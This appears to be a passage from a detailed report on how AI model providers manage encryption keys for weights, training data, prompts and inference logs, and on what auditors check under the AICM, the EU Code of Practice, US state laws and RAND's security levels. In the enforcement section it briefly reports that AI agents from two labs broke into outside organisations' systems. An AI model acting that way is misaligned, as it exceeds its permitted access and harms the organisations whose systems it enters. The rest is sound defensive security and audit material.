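# Keys that protect AI model weights, training data and logs: how model providers control them and what auditors check

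## What the keys protect, how they work and what an audit is

Companies that develop large AI models encrypt their most valuable files. Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a key, which is a short string of random bits. The company can then guard a 32-byte key instead of guarding a terabyte of data wherever it goes. Key management is the work of creating keys, deciding which people and programs may use them, recording each use, and retiring and destroying them. An auditor who wants to know whether outsiders or staff could copy a model has to examine key management, because a file can be properly encrypted on disk while two hundred engineers have permission to decrypt it.

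### The model provider and its four assets

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for cloud security, published the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* in 2026. The guidelines define a model provider as an organisation that develops, trains and distributes AI models that others build on. Under the guidelines, a provider should protect its model weights, training data and logs, as well as the prompts it uses in training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower material).

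Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. A leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists possible attackers from amateur hackers to nation-states. A thief avoids that cost and can run the stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND noted that, besides the weights, the thief would need only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so whoever holds the file can remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

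Weights stay sensitive until the provider publishes them, after which, as RAND observes, guarding particular copies is pointless. Unpublished weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but a dangerous capability does not fade at the same rate. Old checkpoints therefore deserve more care than their age suggests. One saved before safety training would be more useful to an abuser than the finished model because it lacks the safeguards.

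Much training data comes from public websites or commercial data sellers, RAND notes, so the provider never had exclusive control of it. A rival would gain most from the parts that took money or judgement to assemble, such as licensed archives and carefully filtered collections, while criminals would look for personal records. Personal records can also stay sensitive after a fixed-term data licence has ended, since a leaked medical record can harm the person it describes for decades.

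Training and fine-tuning prompts are the written instructions and worked examples that teach a model how to behave. Competitors would want them because they reveal the provider's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) argues that techniques and design know-how can bring large commercial and strategic advantages, and that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A prompt collection is similarly small and portable. Its value as know-how probably lasts until rivals work out the same methods. Prompts that a customer supplied for fine-tuning may also contain that customer's business records, and how long those stay sensitive does not depend on rivals' progress.

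Inference logs record what users sent to a model and the model's responses. Blackmailers, intelligence services and a customer's business rivals all have reasons to want them. How long an entry stays sensitive depends on what the user typed. A password is sensitive only until its owner changes it, while a question about a diagnosis may be sensitive for life. The provider cannot easily tell in advance which entries will stay sensitive, so it makes sense to treat a whole batch of logs as if it were all as sensitive as its worst entry, and to delete it early. The Cloud Security Alliance lists weak control over the retention of prompt histories among the risks that a provider's encryption programme should address.

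### Symmetric and public-key encryption

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. The usual algorithm is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with a 256-bit key. There are 2^256 such keys, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so trying them all is impractical. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs AES in a mode named GCM, which also computes a short authentication tag over the data. If anyone alters the encrypted file, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. This matters for weights because an undetected change to the numbers would change the model. Symmetric encryption is fast enough for very large files, but someone has to deliver the same secret key to everyone who needs to read the data.

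Public-key encryption uses a pair of mathematically related keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt, so nobody has to deliver a secret key first. It is slower than encryption with a single shared key and produces larger outputs, so engineers mostly reserve it for short messages, mainly other keys. AWS, for example, lets a customer bring its own key and uses RSA, a public-key algorithm, to protect that key on its way into Amazon's hardware. Key pairs can also produce digital signatures. The private key signs a file, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A signature on a checkpoint shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but doesn't keep the checkpoint secret.

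### Envelope encryption of a one-terabyte checkpoint

A provider would like to keep the key that encrypts a checkpoint in a key management system (KMS), a central service that creates keys, enforces who may use them and records their use. It would also like the key never to leave the KMS, but then the KMS would have to encrypt the checkpoint itself, and it cannot take in that much data at once. Google's KMS accepts at most 64 KiB per request, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*. A one-terabyte checkpoint, which holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each, would therefore need about 15 million requests.

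Envelope encryption gets around this with two keys. A data key *d* encrypts the checkpoint *M*, and a wrapping key *k*, which stays inside the KMS, encrypts ("wraps") the data key:

*C* = Encrypt(*d*, *M*)  and  *w* = Encrypt(*k*, *d*)

The provider stores *C* and *w*, both of which are useless to anyone without access to *k*. In practice, the steps are as follows.

1. A machine in the training cluster generates the data key, 256 random bits. Google Cloud recommends doing this locally. In the variant that AWS's *Generate data keys* describes, the KMS generates the data key and returns it in two forms, readable and wrapped, which makes step 3 unnecessary.
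2. The machine encrypts the checkpoint with the data key. No part of the checkpoint goes to the KMS.
3. The machine sends the 32-byte data key to the KMS, which encrypts it under the wrapping key and sends back the result.
4. The machine stores the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key side by side, then erases the readable data key from its memory.
5. Weeks later, a machine that is about to serve the model fetches both items and sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. The KMS checks that this machine's account has permission to use the wrapping key, unwraps the data key and returns it.
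6. The serving machine decrypts the checkpoint and loads the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model.

Large storage systems use many data keys at step 2 instead of one. Google Cloud, for example, splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and gives each chunk its own data key. With four-gigabyte chunks, the checkpoint would have 250 data keys, and a thief who obtained one could read 0.4% of the model.

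The provider can also move the terabyte checkpoint to a new wrapping key without re-encrypting it, by unwrapping and rewrapping only the 32-byte data key. Because one wrapping key can cover thousands of data keys, a company with an enormous number of encrypted objects has fairly few wrapping keys to watch.

Its weak point is step 5, where the data key leaves the KMS. A machine that keeps a copy can decrypt that checkpoint at any time without another request to the KMS, and AWS states that its KMS does not store, manage or track data keys. The KMS therefore controls the key's release but not its later use. A provider can set stricter conditions for release, for instance by requiring attestation (a signed statement from the hardware about the code it is running), but the data key still leaves the KMS.

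### What the KMS and the HSM each contribute

The KMS controls who can use the keys. Google's internal KMS lists the services and users that may use each wrapping key, and it logs every operation. A hardware security module (HSM) has the narrower job of performing operations with a key inside a tamper-resistant device, without revealing the key. AWS states that the wrapping keys in its service never leave the HSMs in readable form; when a key is idle, the HSM encrypts it under another key and the service writes the result to ordinary storage.

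A KMS can work without HSMs, so knowing that a provider uses a KMS is not enough to judge how well it protects its wrapping keys. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes two options for customers. Software-protected keys meet Level 1 of FIPS 140-2, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Hardware-protected keys stay in HSMs validated at Level 3, and the programs that answer customers' requests never handle them in decrypted form.

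A second wrapping key can protect the first, and a third can protect the second, but AWS says the key at the top has to exist in readable form. In 2024 Google kept its top key only in the working memory of a limited number of dedicated machines, apart from a backup on hardware devices in physical safes that a few employees could open.

An HSM prevents theft of the wrapping key, but it cannot distinguish a legitimate request from an intruder's. An intruder who has taken over the serving system's account can send a wrapped data key to the KMS, and a working HSM will unwrap it. The provider has to rely on permissions and on somebody reading the logs to guard against this misuse.

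### What encryption at rest stops and what it leaves open

Everything so far concerns encryption at rest, the encryption of stored data. Microsoft illustrates its purpose with a hard drive that an attacker removes during careless maintenance and plugs into another computer. Without the keys, the attacker cannot read the data. Nor can someone who copies a whole storage system or a backup tape. A storage administrator without access to the keys can move, copy or delete an encrypted checkpoint, but cannot read it. Google Cloud counts this limit on its own engineers among the main benefits of encryption at rest.

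Encryption at rest protects data only from those who cannot decrypt it. With the default encryption of the large clouds, many people and programs may be able to decrypt it. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, automatically encrypts stored data and decrypts it for any program with permission to read the file. By default, Google owns the keys, often uses the same wrapping key for several customers, and gives customers no log of the keys' use. An assessor therefore needs to ask who can cause the weights to be decrypted, because a model provider that relies on such defaults can truthfully say that it encrypts its weights at rest without controlling any of the keys.

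RAND's report reflects this in its five security levels, which are defined by the attackers they should stop. It places 256-bit encryption with keys in a KMS at level 2, and warns that the threat model for that level leaves out insiders. Level 3, which covers insiders and criminal syndicates, bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them. Staff must instead work through software that answers limited requests. The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts and on published cases of attacks, so they are informed judgement and not a measurement of how often each defence fails, though the point that reading the weights allows copying hardly depends on expert judgement. A later RAND guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, also lists role-based limits on access to the weights as a control separate from encrypting them.

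The other gap is memory, because an accelerator needs the weights in readable form to multiply by them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a serving system copies the weights into accelerator memory when it starts and keeps them there for as long as it runs. On the accelerators it discusses, even confidential computing, which isolates a workload from the machine's operator, restricts access to that memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. Jain and colleagues have some reason to stress this gap because they are proposing a defence for it, but their account of where the weights sit follows from how the chips work.

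According to Microsoft, readable data can also return to disk through the file where an operating system moves overflowing memory, the crash dump it writes when a program fails, and ordinary application logs. A crash dump from a serving machine might contain users' prompts or part of a model being loaded onto the accelerator, and the checkpoint's data key would not protect it. An inventory that covers only the official checkpoint store will miss these copies.

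### How an audit gathers evidence

An audit compares what an organisation does with criteria that the parties know beforehand. One criterion for keys might be that only the serving system's account may unwrap the data keys of production checkpoints. The controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's framework are published criteria of this kind, though most are more general.

The most developed source on the theory of audit evidence is a financial auditing standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. The PCAOB is the board that oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, and those auditors use *AS 2201* to test controls over financial reporting. The standard does not govern audits of AI companies, but most of its reasoning applies well to them by analogy.

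Once there is a criterion, the auditor establishes the population, which is the complete set of things the criterion applies to. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, an auditor reviewing secure software development obtains an inventory of models and checks that it is complete by comparing it with training job logs, code repositories and deployment systems. The equivalent for keys is to start from storage, because a list exported from the KMS shows wrapping keys but omits data keys, which a KMS like Amazon's does not track. The list also omits any checkpoint saved without encryption, which is the item an auditor would most like to find.

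Most populations are too large to examine in full, so the auditor draws a sample. A small sample usually catches frequent violations but almost never catches an isolated one. Suppose a serving system made 10,000 unwrap requests in a year and the auditor examines 25 at random. If one request in ten broke the rule, the chance that the sample contains at least one violation is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. If one in a hundred did, the chance drops to 22%. If exactly one of the 10,000 requests was a theft, the chance that the sample includes it is 0.25%.

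That difference weakens the analogy with accounting. The PCAOB lets a control count as effective despite an occasional deviation, which is reasonable when the concern is a material error in the accounts. But one wrongful unwrap can expose an entire model, so an auditor of keys should investigate any unexplained request as an incident, whatever the sample's error rate.

Auditors also assess the design and operation of a control separately. Design effectiveness means that the control would achieve its purpose if competent people operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness means that they did so throughout the audit period. For example, the rule about the serving account might be well designed but fail in operation because an administrator gave six engineers permission to unwrap during an outage in March, and nobody withdrew it until July. A control can also be badly designed but faithfully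 carried out, such as a quarterly review of permissions that covers the wrong list of keys.

There are four ways of gathering the evidence, and AS 2201 ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Applied to the rule about the serving account, they look like this, from weakest to strongest:

- **Asking.** The auditor asks the head of the key-management team which accounts can unwrap production data keys. The answer may be honest and out of date. The standard states flatly that inquiry alone is not sufficient.
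- **Observing.** The auditor watches an administrator open the KMS and display the permissions on the wrapping key. This shows the real setting, but only at that moment, and the administrator knew that the auditor was coming.
- **Inspecting records.** The auditor obtains the history of permission changes and the log of unwrap requests for the year, and compares the accounts in them with the approved list. The six engineers from March would turn up here.
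- **Repeating the control.** The auditor sends the KMS an unwrap request for a test data key from an account that should have no permission, and confirms that the KMS rejects it. No one's description of the system comes into it.

The ranking is a guide to strength and doesn't account for how much time each method covers. A test request rejected in November is strong evidence that the control worked then, but not that it worked in March, so the auditor also needs the year's records to judge operating effectiveness. The PCAOB also expects more evidence where a control carries more risk. For the wrapping key that protects a provider's best unreleased model, that would mean repeating the test on several dates and from several kinds of account, and searching the whole log instead of sampling it.

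## What standards, codes and laws ask of model providers

Auditors of encryption keys can take their criteria from an industry framework, a code of practice, a law or a general security standard. Laws bind every company within their scope, while a provider takes on the others voluntarily by signing a code, promising compliance to a customer or applying for a certificate. Almost all the detail about keys is in the voluntary documents. The laws, which can lead to fines, mostly impose only a general duty to protect the model or to describe how the company protects it.

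### The AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM), the Cloud Security Alliance's voluntary framework for AI security, has the longest list of criteria for keys. Version 1.1 contains 247 controls in 18 domains and divides responsibility for meeting them among five roles (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A model provider trains the model, an application provider builds a product on it, and an orchestrated service provider runs the layer between them. A cloud service provider supplies the machines, and the AI customer uses the result.

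One company may have several of these roles. A laboratory that rents its machines and sells its own chatbot is both a model provider and an application provider, and its wrapping keys may well be stored in a cloud company's HSMs. The auditor then has to establish which company is responsible for each control. The cloud company can prove that its HSMs work, but it doesn't decide which of the laboratory's engineers may use the keys inside them.

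Each control has a specification, usually a sentence or two on what the organisation must do, followed by around ten suggested checks for the auditor. Auditors assess the organisation against the specification. The Cloud Security Alliance expects them to adapt the checks using professional judgement, so missing one does not automatically mean failing the control.

Twenty-one of the controls make up the cryptography, encryption and key management (CEK) domain. The table's last column lists every fixed interval, named algorithm or protocol, and numbered technical standard that appears in a control or in its checks for model providers.

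| Control | Subject | What the provider must do | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEK-01 | Policy | Keep an approved policy on encryption and keys | Yearly review |
| CEK-02 | Roles | Define who is responsible for what | Yearly review |
| CEK-03 | Data protection | Protect data at rest, in transit and, where applicable, in use | AES-256, TLS 1.2+, FIPS 140-2/3 (all as examples) |
| CEK-04 | Algorithms | Match industry-standard algorithms to the data's sensitivity | None |
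| CEK-05 | Change management | Review and approve changes to encryption technology | None |
| CEK-06 | Cost and benefit | Weigh the downstream effects of such changes | None |
| CEK-07 | Risk management | Run a risk programme for encryption and keys | None |
| CEK-08 | Customer keys | Let customers manage their own data encryption keys | None |
| CEK-09 | Audit | Audit encryption and key management according to risk | Yearly minimum |
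| CEK-10 | Generation | Create keys with accepted libraries and a specified random number generator | FIPS 140-2/3, SP 800-90A (both as examples) |
| CEK-11 | Purpose | Give each key a single purpose | None |
| CEK-12 | Rotation | Replace keys according to a calculated cryptoperiod | None |
| CEK-13 | Revocation | Withdraw keys early after a compromise or a departure | None |
| CEK-14 | Destruction | Destroy keys that nobody needs any more | None |
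| CEK-15 | Activation | Keep new keys unusable until someone authorises them | None |
| CEK-16 | Suspension | Approve each move into or out of suspension | None |
| CEK-17 | Deactivation | Deactivate keys on their expiry date | None |
| CEK-18 | Archiving | Hold archived keys in a secure store with minimal access | None |
| CEK-19 | Compromise | Restrict compromised keys, in the end to decryption only | None |
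| CEK-20 | Recovery | Weigh continuity of service against the risk of exposing keys | None |
| CEK-21 | Inventory | Track all keys and every change in their status | None |

### Policy, data protection and audit

CEK-01 requires the provider to approve, communicate and apply a written policy, and to review it at least once a year or after a significant change. The auditor checks that the policy covers model weights, training data and fine-tuning prompts, and that it has rules for generating, replacing and destroying keys, for algorithms and storage, and for access by role. Senior management's approval must be on record, for example in minutes. The policy needs an owner, and each task under it needs a named person or a well-defined team. The auditor also looks for evidence that the relevant engineers have received the policy and that the people who handle keys have been trained in it.

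For CEK-01, the auditor checks paperwork and also inspects the encryption settings on model files, the logs of key use during deployment, and any monitoring the provider has for unencrypted traffic to its models. The provider should also have encryption clauses in its contracts with data suppliers and with companies that build on its models, or record the risk of having none.

CEK-01's list of assets that the policy must protect omits inference logs, although CEK-03 covers them. An auditor who worked from CEK-01 alone could accept a policy that doesn't mention users' conversations. The examples of a "significant change" include deploying a new model version. Some companies release one every few weeks and would have to review the policy just as often if they took this literally. A dated note confirming that the policy still fits the new version is probably enough.

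CEK-03 requires the provider to protect data at rest, in transit "and, where applicable, in-use", using cryptographic libraries certified to approved standards. Data at rest means the weights, training datasets, logs and other stored artefacts. Data in transit means prompts and answers exchanged with customers, as well as data moving between the provider's own systems. The checks suggest AES-256 for storage and TLS 1.2 or later (the protocol that encrypts web connections) for data in transit. Keys for customer-facing interfaces and logging pipelines come under the same central management as all other keys. Any exception needs a written risk assessment, an approval and a compensating measure.

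None of the 12 checks under CEK-03 deals specifically with data in use, so an auditor could complete them all without asking what protects the weights in accelerator memory. The control includes the words "where applicable" but gives no test of when protection in use applies. It seems obvious that it applies to the weights of a valuable unreleased model, so the auditor should add a check that the provider either isolates accelerator memory in a trusted execution environment (TEE) or records the gap as an exception.

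CEK-09 covers audits of the key-management system. Their frequency should depend on the system's exposure to risk, but they should take place at least once a year and preferably continuously. Any security event should also trigger an audit, as should changes to model development pipelines, training infrastructure or cryptographic services. The scope includes model storage, training environments, encryption at run time, and the protection of inputs, outputs and checkpoints. The auditors must be independent of the development, training and infrastructure teams that manage the models. The provider must record each finding and set a deadline for fixing it.

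In continuous auditing, a program might compare the permissions on every wrapping key with an approved list each hour. This would detect an emergency permission that nobody withdrew, but not an approved list that was far too long, so a provider with good automation still needs the yearly review by people.

The independence rule also has a gap. It does not expressly require auditors to be independent of the security team, which runs the KMS at many companies. A security team that audited its own KMS could argue that it had met the wording of the rule, though hardly the purpose. CEK-09 does not require an outside firm, so an internal audit department could do the audit. A more general control, A&A-02, requires independent assessments at least yearly, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend assessors who are independent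 of the teams that develop and operate the systems. An assessor can reasonably apply that broader test to keys. The term "security event" also needs a definition, because a large company's monitoring may raise thousands of alerts a day. The provider and the auditor should agree in advance which alerts count as security events, and should include any unexplained use of a key that protects weights.

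### The EU's duty and the Code that spells it out

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not define "adequate" or mention encryption or keys. When the Cloud Security Alliance compared its AI Controls Matrix with the Act, it found no counterpart for 85 of the 247 controls and only a partial one for another 112. Bregkou explains that the Act does not prescribe infrastructure security.

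The detail is in a voluntary code. The Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, gives providers a way to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. Appendix 4.2 of the chapter deals with unreleased weights, and signatories commit to the following measures:

- They keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where the weights are stored.
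- They control access on those devices and set alerts for copying to devices that they do not manage.
- They encrypt the weights during transport and storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security, and store the keys securely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).
- They decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only to non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.
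- They use confidential computing "as appropriate", in hardware-based TEEs that can attest to what they are running.
- They admit only the staff who need to be there to data centres and other sensitive sites, and inspect those sites regularly.

The Code's rule on key storage is unusually specific in naming TPMs, security chips that each normally belong to a single computer and guard small secrets for it. A large provider more often keeps its wrapping keys in HSMs that serve thousands of machines. In 2024 the American National Security Agency and its partners also advised organisations to keep keys in HSMs. This differs from the measure the Code lists, but signatories may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, which here is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights during transport and at rest. Well-run HSMs should easily meet that objective. An auditor should therefore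 ask for the written justification that the Code requires for any substitute, rather than fail a provider for lacking TPMs.

The rule on memory is easier to test. It forbids a serving machine from writing the decrypted checkpoint to its local disk to restart faster. An auditor can look for such a copy, and for overflow files and crash dumps.

The chapter covers the people who control keys only indirectly. Signatories must explicitly authorise the software and people with access to the weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check it at least every six months. They must limit the number of people who can reach the weights except through a hardened interface. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who may gain access to unreleased weights or to "systems that manage the access to such parameters". That phrase must include the KMS, so the checks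 also cover its administrators. The security appendix has no rule on replacing, logging or destroying keys. It also has no encryption rule for training data, prompts or inference logs, so a provider could satisfy the whole appendix while leaving its users' conversations badly protected.

The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, more of a company's older models will qualify for the exemption. The auditor should still check whether an exempt model shares a wrapping key with a newer one, because a careless permission on the old model would then expose the new one. The commitment covers all other models until the provider publishes their weights or securely deletes them, so it still applies to forgotten checkpoints on backup storage.

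Before placing a model on the market, a signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on it. The report describes the attackers the company intends to stop, all the security measures it has taken, and its reasons for any substitute measures. It also includes any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. An auditor can compare what the company told the regulator about its encryption with the actual settings in the KMS. Outside reviews may not exist, because the chapter calls for them where internal expertise is inadequate and lets the company judge whether it is.

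### Who signed, and how the EU enforces the duty

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Companies subject to Article 55 of the Act that don't sign the code must still show adequate protection in some other way.

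The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission describes technical talks with providers as its first choice.

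The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

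OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly among the recipients, after their AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers she quotes argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the binding duty may not cover a checkpoint stolen while the company is still testing it internally. Signatories of the Code, however, have promised protection throughout the model lifecycle.

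The topics Virkkunen has made public are security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. A company could truthfully answer a question about theft by saying that it encrypts its weights and keeps the keys in HSMs, without revealing how many engineers can decrypt the weights. The AI Office is unlikely to inspect every provider's permissions itself, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For now, detailed evidence about keys is more likely to come from auditors and the companies.

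### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law does not specify those practices or mention keys, but the developer must follow its own framework, and a violation can cost it up to $1 million.

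The wording of the framework therefore matters. If a company writes that two security officers must jointly approve any change to the permissions on the keys that protect its model weights, the state can enforce that commitment and an auditor can test it. Writing that it uses industry-standard encryption commits the company to very little. A cautious legal department will tend to prefer the vaguer wording, so the law may discourage the detail an outside assessor would want.

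New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

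None of the four laws, including the EU's, has a specific rule for encryption keys, but the Illinois audits could still cover them. Once a company's framework promises to limit who can decrypt its weights, an independent auditor can compare that promise with the permissions in the KMS. If the frameworks stay general, auditors will have to take their criteria for keys from other sources.

### RAND's levels and the general security standards

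One possible source is RAND's report on securing model weights, which describes the attackers behind its five security levels in terms of people, time and money:

- Level 1 stops amateurs, roughly one capable person with several days and $1,000.
- Level 2 stops professional but opportunistic attackers, comparable to one person with several weeks and $10,000.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. The benchmark is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million.
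- Level 4 stops the standard operations of leading state cyber organisations, on the scale of 100 people with a year and $10 million.
- Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states, on the scale of 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion.

A provider cannot claim level 3 just because it stores keys well, since that level also bars authorised staff from reading the weights directly. The levels are non-binding research recommendations, but signatories of the Code must tell the European AI Office in their reports how far their security measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code names RAND's report as an example.

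Auditors also use standards that were not written for AI. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, now in Revision 5. Its control on key management, SC-12, requires an organisation to manage its keys in accordance with "organization-defined requirements for key generation, distribution, storage, access, and destruction". The organisation sets these requirements itself, and the auditor checks the organisation against them. US federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, but an AI company has to follow it only if a contract or government programme requires it.

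ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is just as general. Control 8.24 in its 2022 edition requires rules for the effective use of cryptography, including key management, but leaves their content to the organisation. In a SOC 2 report, an American form of audit report, an accounting firm assesses a service company against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The relevant criterion, CC6.1, covers restricting access to information. It lists protecting encryption keys as a "point of focus", which the auditor considers but need not treat as a separate requirement. Two companies can therefore both hold an ISO certificate or a clean SOC 2 report while having very different rules about who may decrypt their most valuable files.

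NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57 Part 1, Revision 5, 2020) suggests a two-year limit on using a symmetric key to encrypt data or wrap other keys. NIST presents the limit as a suggestion to adjust for circumstances, but an auditor can use it as a starting point.

### Where the criteria give a pass mark

Of the 21 CEK controls, 16 contain no fixed value. Three (CEK-01, CEK-02 and CEK-09) fix only a yearly interval. The technical values in CEK-03 and CEK-10 are examples, so a provider could use something else and argue that it is equivalent.

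Some controls work well without a number because the answer is yes or no. For example, an auditor can check whether a key has only one purpose (CEK-11) or whether an expired key still encrypts new files (CEK-17). Words such as "regularly", "periodically" and "authorised", which recur throughout the checks, are harder to apply.

The AICM sets no limit on how long a provider may keep a wrapping key or how many people may change the permissions on it. Suppose one provider replaces its wrapping keys every year and lets four people change the permissions on them, while another replaces its keys every ten years and lets forty. CEK-12 requires rotation according to a calculated cryptoperiod, and the second provider has a written calculation for its ten-year period and follows it. Management has also approved all forty people. An auditor may think the calculation poor and the forty people absurd,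 but has no AICM figure to cite against either. NIST's suggested two-year period would help the auditor challenge the ten-year one. There is no comparable figure for the number of people, since the EU Code only commits signatories to "limiting the number" of those with direct access to the weights.

There are good reasons for leaving numbers out. Providers arrange their systems differently, and a rule that suits a company with its own data centres may make no sense for one that rents from three clouds. Numbers and named technologies also go out of date. The AICM's checks mention FIPS 140-2, although NIST had planned to move the last certificates under that standard to its historical list in September 2026, three months after the guidelines appeared. The EU Code's rule names one device, the TPM, and so needed a clause letting companies use something better. A fixed limit can also become a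 target. If a standard allowed ten key administrators, a company with four might feel free to add more.

The objection to flexible wording is that it lets the company define the requirements it is audited against. The company chooses the cryptoperiod, defines "authorised", decides which systems carry the most risk, and often selects and pays the auditor. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the company with forty administrators, and a customer who saw only that it had passed could not tell which view had prevailed. A company under commercial pressure will also find it much easier to dispute an auditor's opinion than a published limit.

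I find the objection stronger for some questions than for others, and the line between them is fairly clear.

A fixed rule on whether to use TPMs, HSMs or other hardware does more harm than good, because the choice depends on how a company has built its systems. Time limits for removing a departing engineer's access to keys, or for reviewing the list of people who can decrypt the weights, depend much less on architecture. The six-month access check in the EU Code shows that drafters can set such limits without dictating the technology.

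Until the frameworks include more numerical limits of this kind, the assessor and the provider can agree on their own in writing before the audit begins. These can cover the longest cryptoperiod, the maximum number of people who may change key permissions, and the time allowed for withdrawing access. If the final report includes the limits, readers can judge whether they were too lenient.

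## Which key does what and who may use it

A limit such as "at most four people may change the permissions on a weights key" is useful only if the auditor can find every weights key and work out who has permissions on it. To do this, the auditor uses the provider's key inventory and the access settings in its KMS. Both show only the keys and permissions in place on the day the auditor looks.

### The key inventory

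CEK-21 requires the KMS to track all cryptographic material and report changes in its status. The Cloud Security Alliance lists what each entry should record. The table shows an invented entry for a wrapping key and how an auditor can use each field.

| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Type and algorithm | Symmetric wrapping key, AES-256 | Whether the provider still uses an algorithm it has banned |
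| Purpose | Wrap the data keys of production checkpoints | Whether the key also protects something else |
| Owner | Head of key management | Whether the owner still works there and knows about the key |
| Associated models | Model A, versions 3.1 and 3.2 | Which checkpoints to treat as stolen if the key leaks |
| Cryptoperiod | 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027 | Whether the key is overdue for replacement |
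| Status | Active | Whether the KMS shows the same status |

The associated models field is probably the most useful and the easiest to fill in badly. If a wrapping key leaks, the security team needs to know within minutes which checkpoints it opens, and an entry such as "production" doesn't identify them.

The auditor also verifies that the provider tracks the keys for weights, prompts, logs and checkpoints separately from its general infrastructure keys. The guidelines give no reason, but separate tracking makes it easier to notice when a model key is missing from the inventory. A large company has thousands of keys for web certificates, laptops and databases, and automated systems create and retire some of them every day. If twelve of its 5,000 keys protect model weights, an inventory could omit all twelve and still be more than 99% complete. Separate tracking also lets the provider review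 the model keys more often and show the list to fewer people, since the list would help a thief choose which key to steal. A reliable tag on each model key is enough to do this without separate software.

"All cryptographic material" is too broad to take literally because it would include every data key, and a large provider may have millions that its KMS doesn't track. The provider can instead list each wrapping key and signing key individually and account for data keys through the encrypted files they belong to. It should put this interpretation in writing before the audit.

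### Finding the keys that the inventory omits

To find omissions, the auditor compares the inventory with lists from other systems, such as the KMS's full list of keys and the model registry. The registry is the provider's catalogue of its models and their versions, which a separate control (DCS-07) requires the provider to maintain.

Suppose the inventory lists 48 model keys and the registry lists 310 checkpoints. The auditor could reconcile them as follows.

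1. Compare the KMS with the inventory. After setting aside the infrastructure keys, the auditor finds 53 model keys in the KMS, five more than in the inventory. Four are leftovers from testing. The fifth protects a research team's checkpoints, and nobody had registered it.
2. Compare the inventory with the KMS. All 48 listed keys should exist there. A missing one might mean that somebody destroyed a key without updating the entry, or that the key is in a cloud account the auditor has not seen.
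3. Trace each checkpoint in the registry to its stored file, and from there to the wrapping key. Of the 310 checkpoints, 302 lead to keys in the inventory and six to the unregistered research key. The other two have no wrapped data key beside them because nobody encrypted them.
4. Search storage for files that the registry omits. Checkpoints are so large that a search by file size will find most of them.

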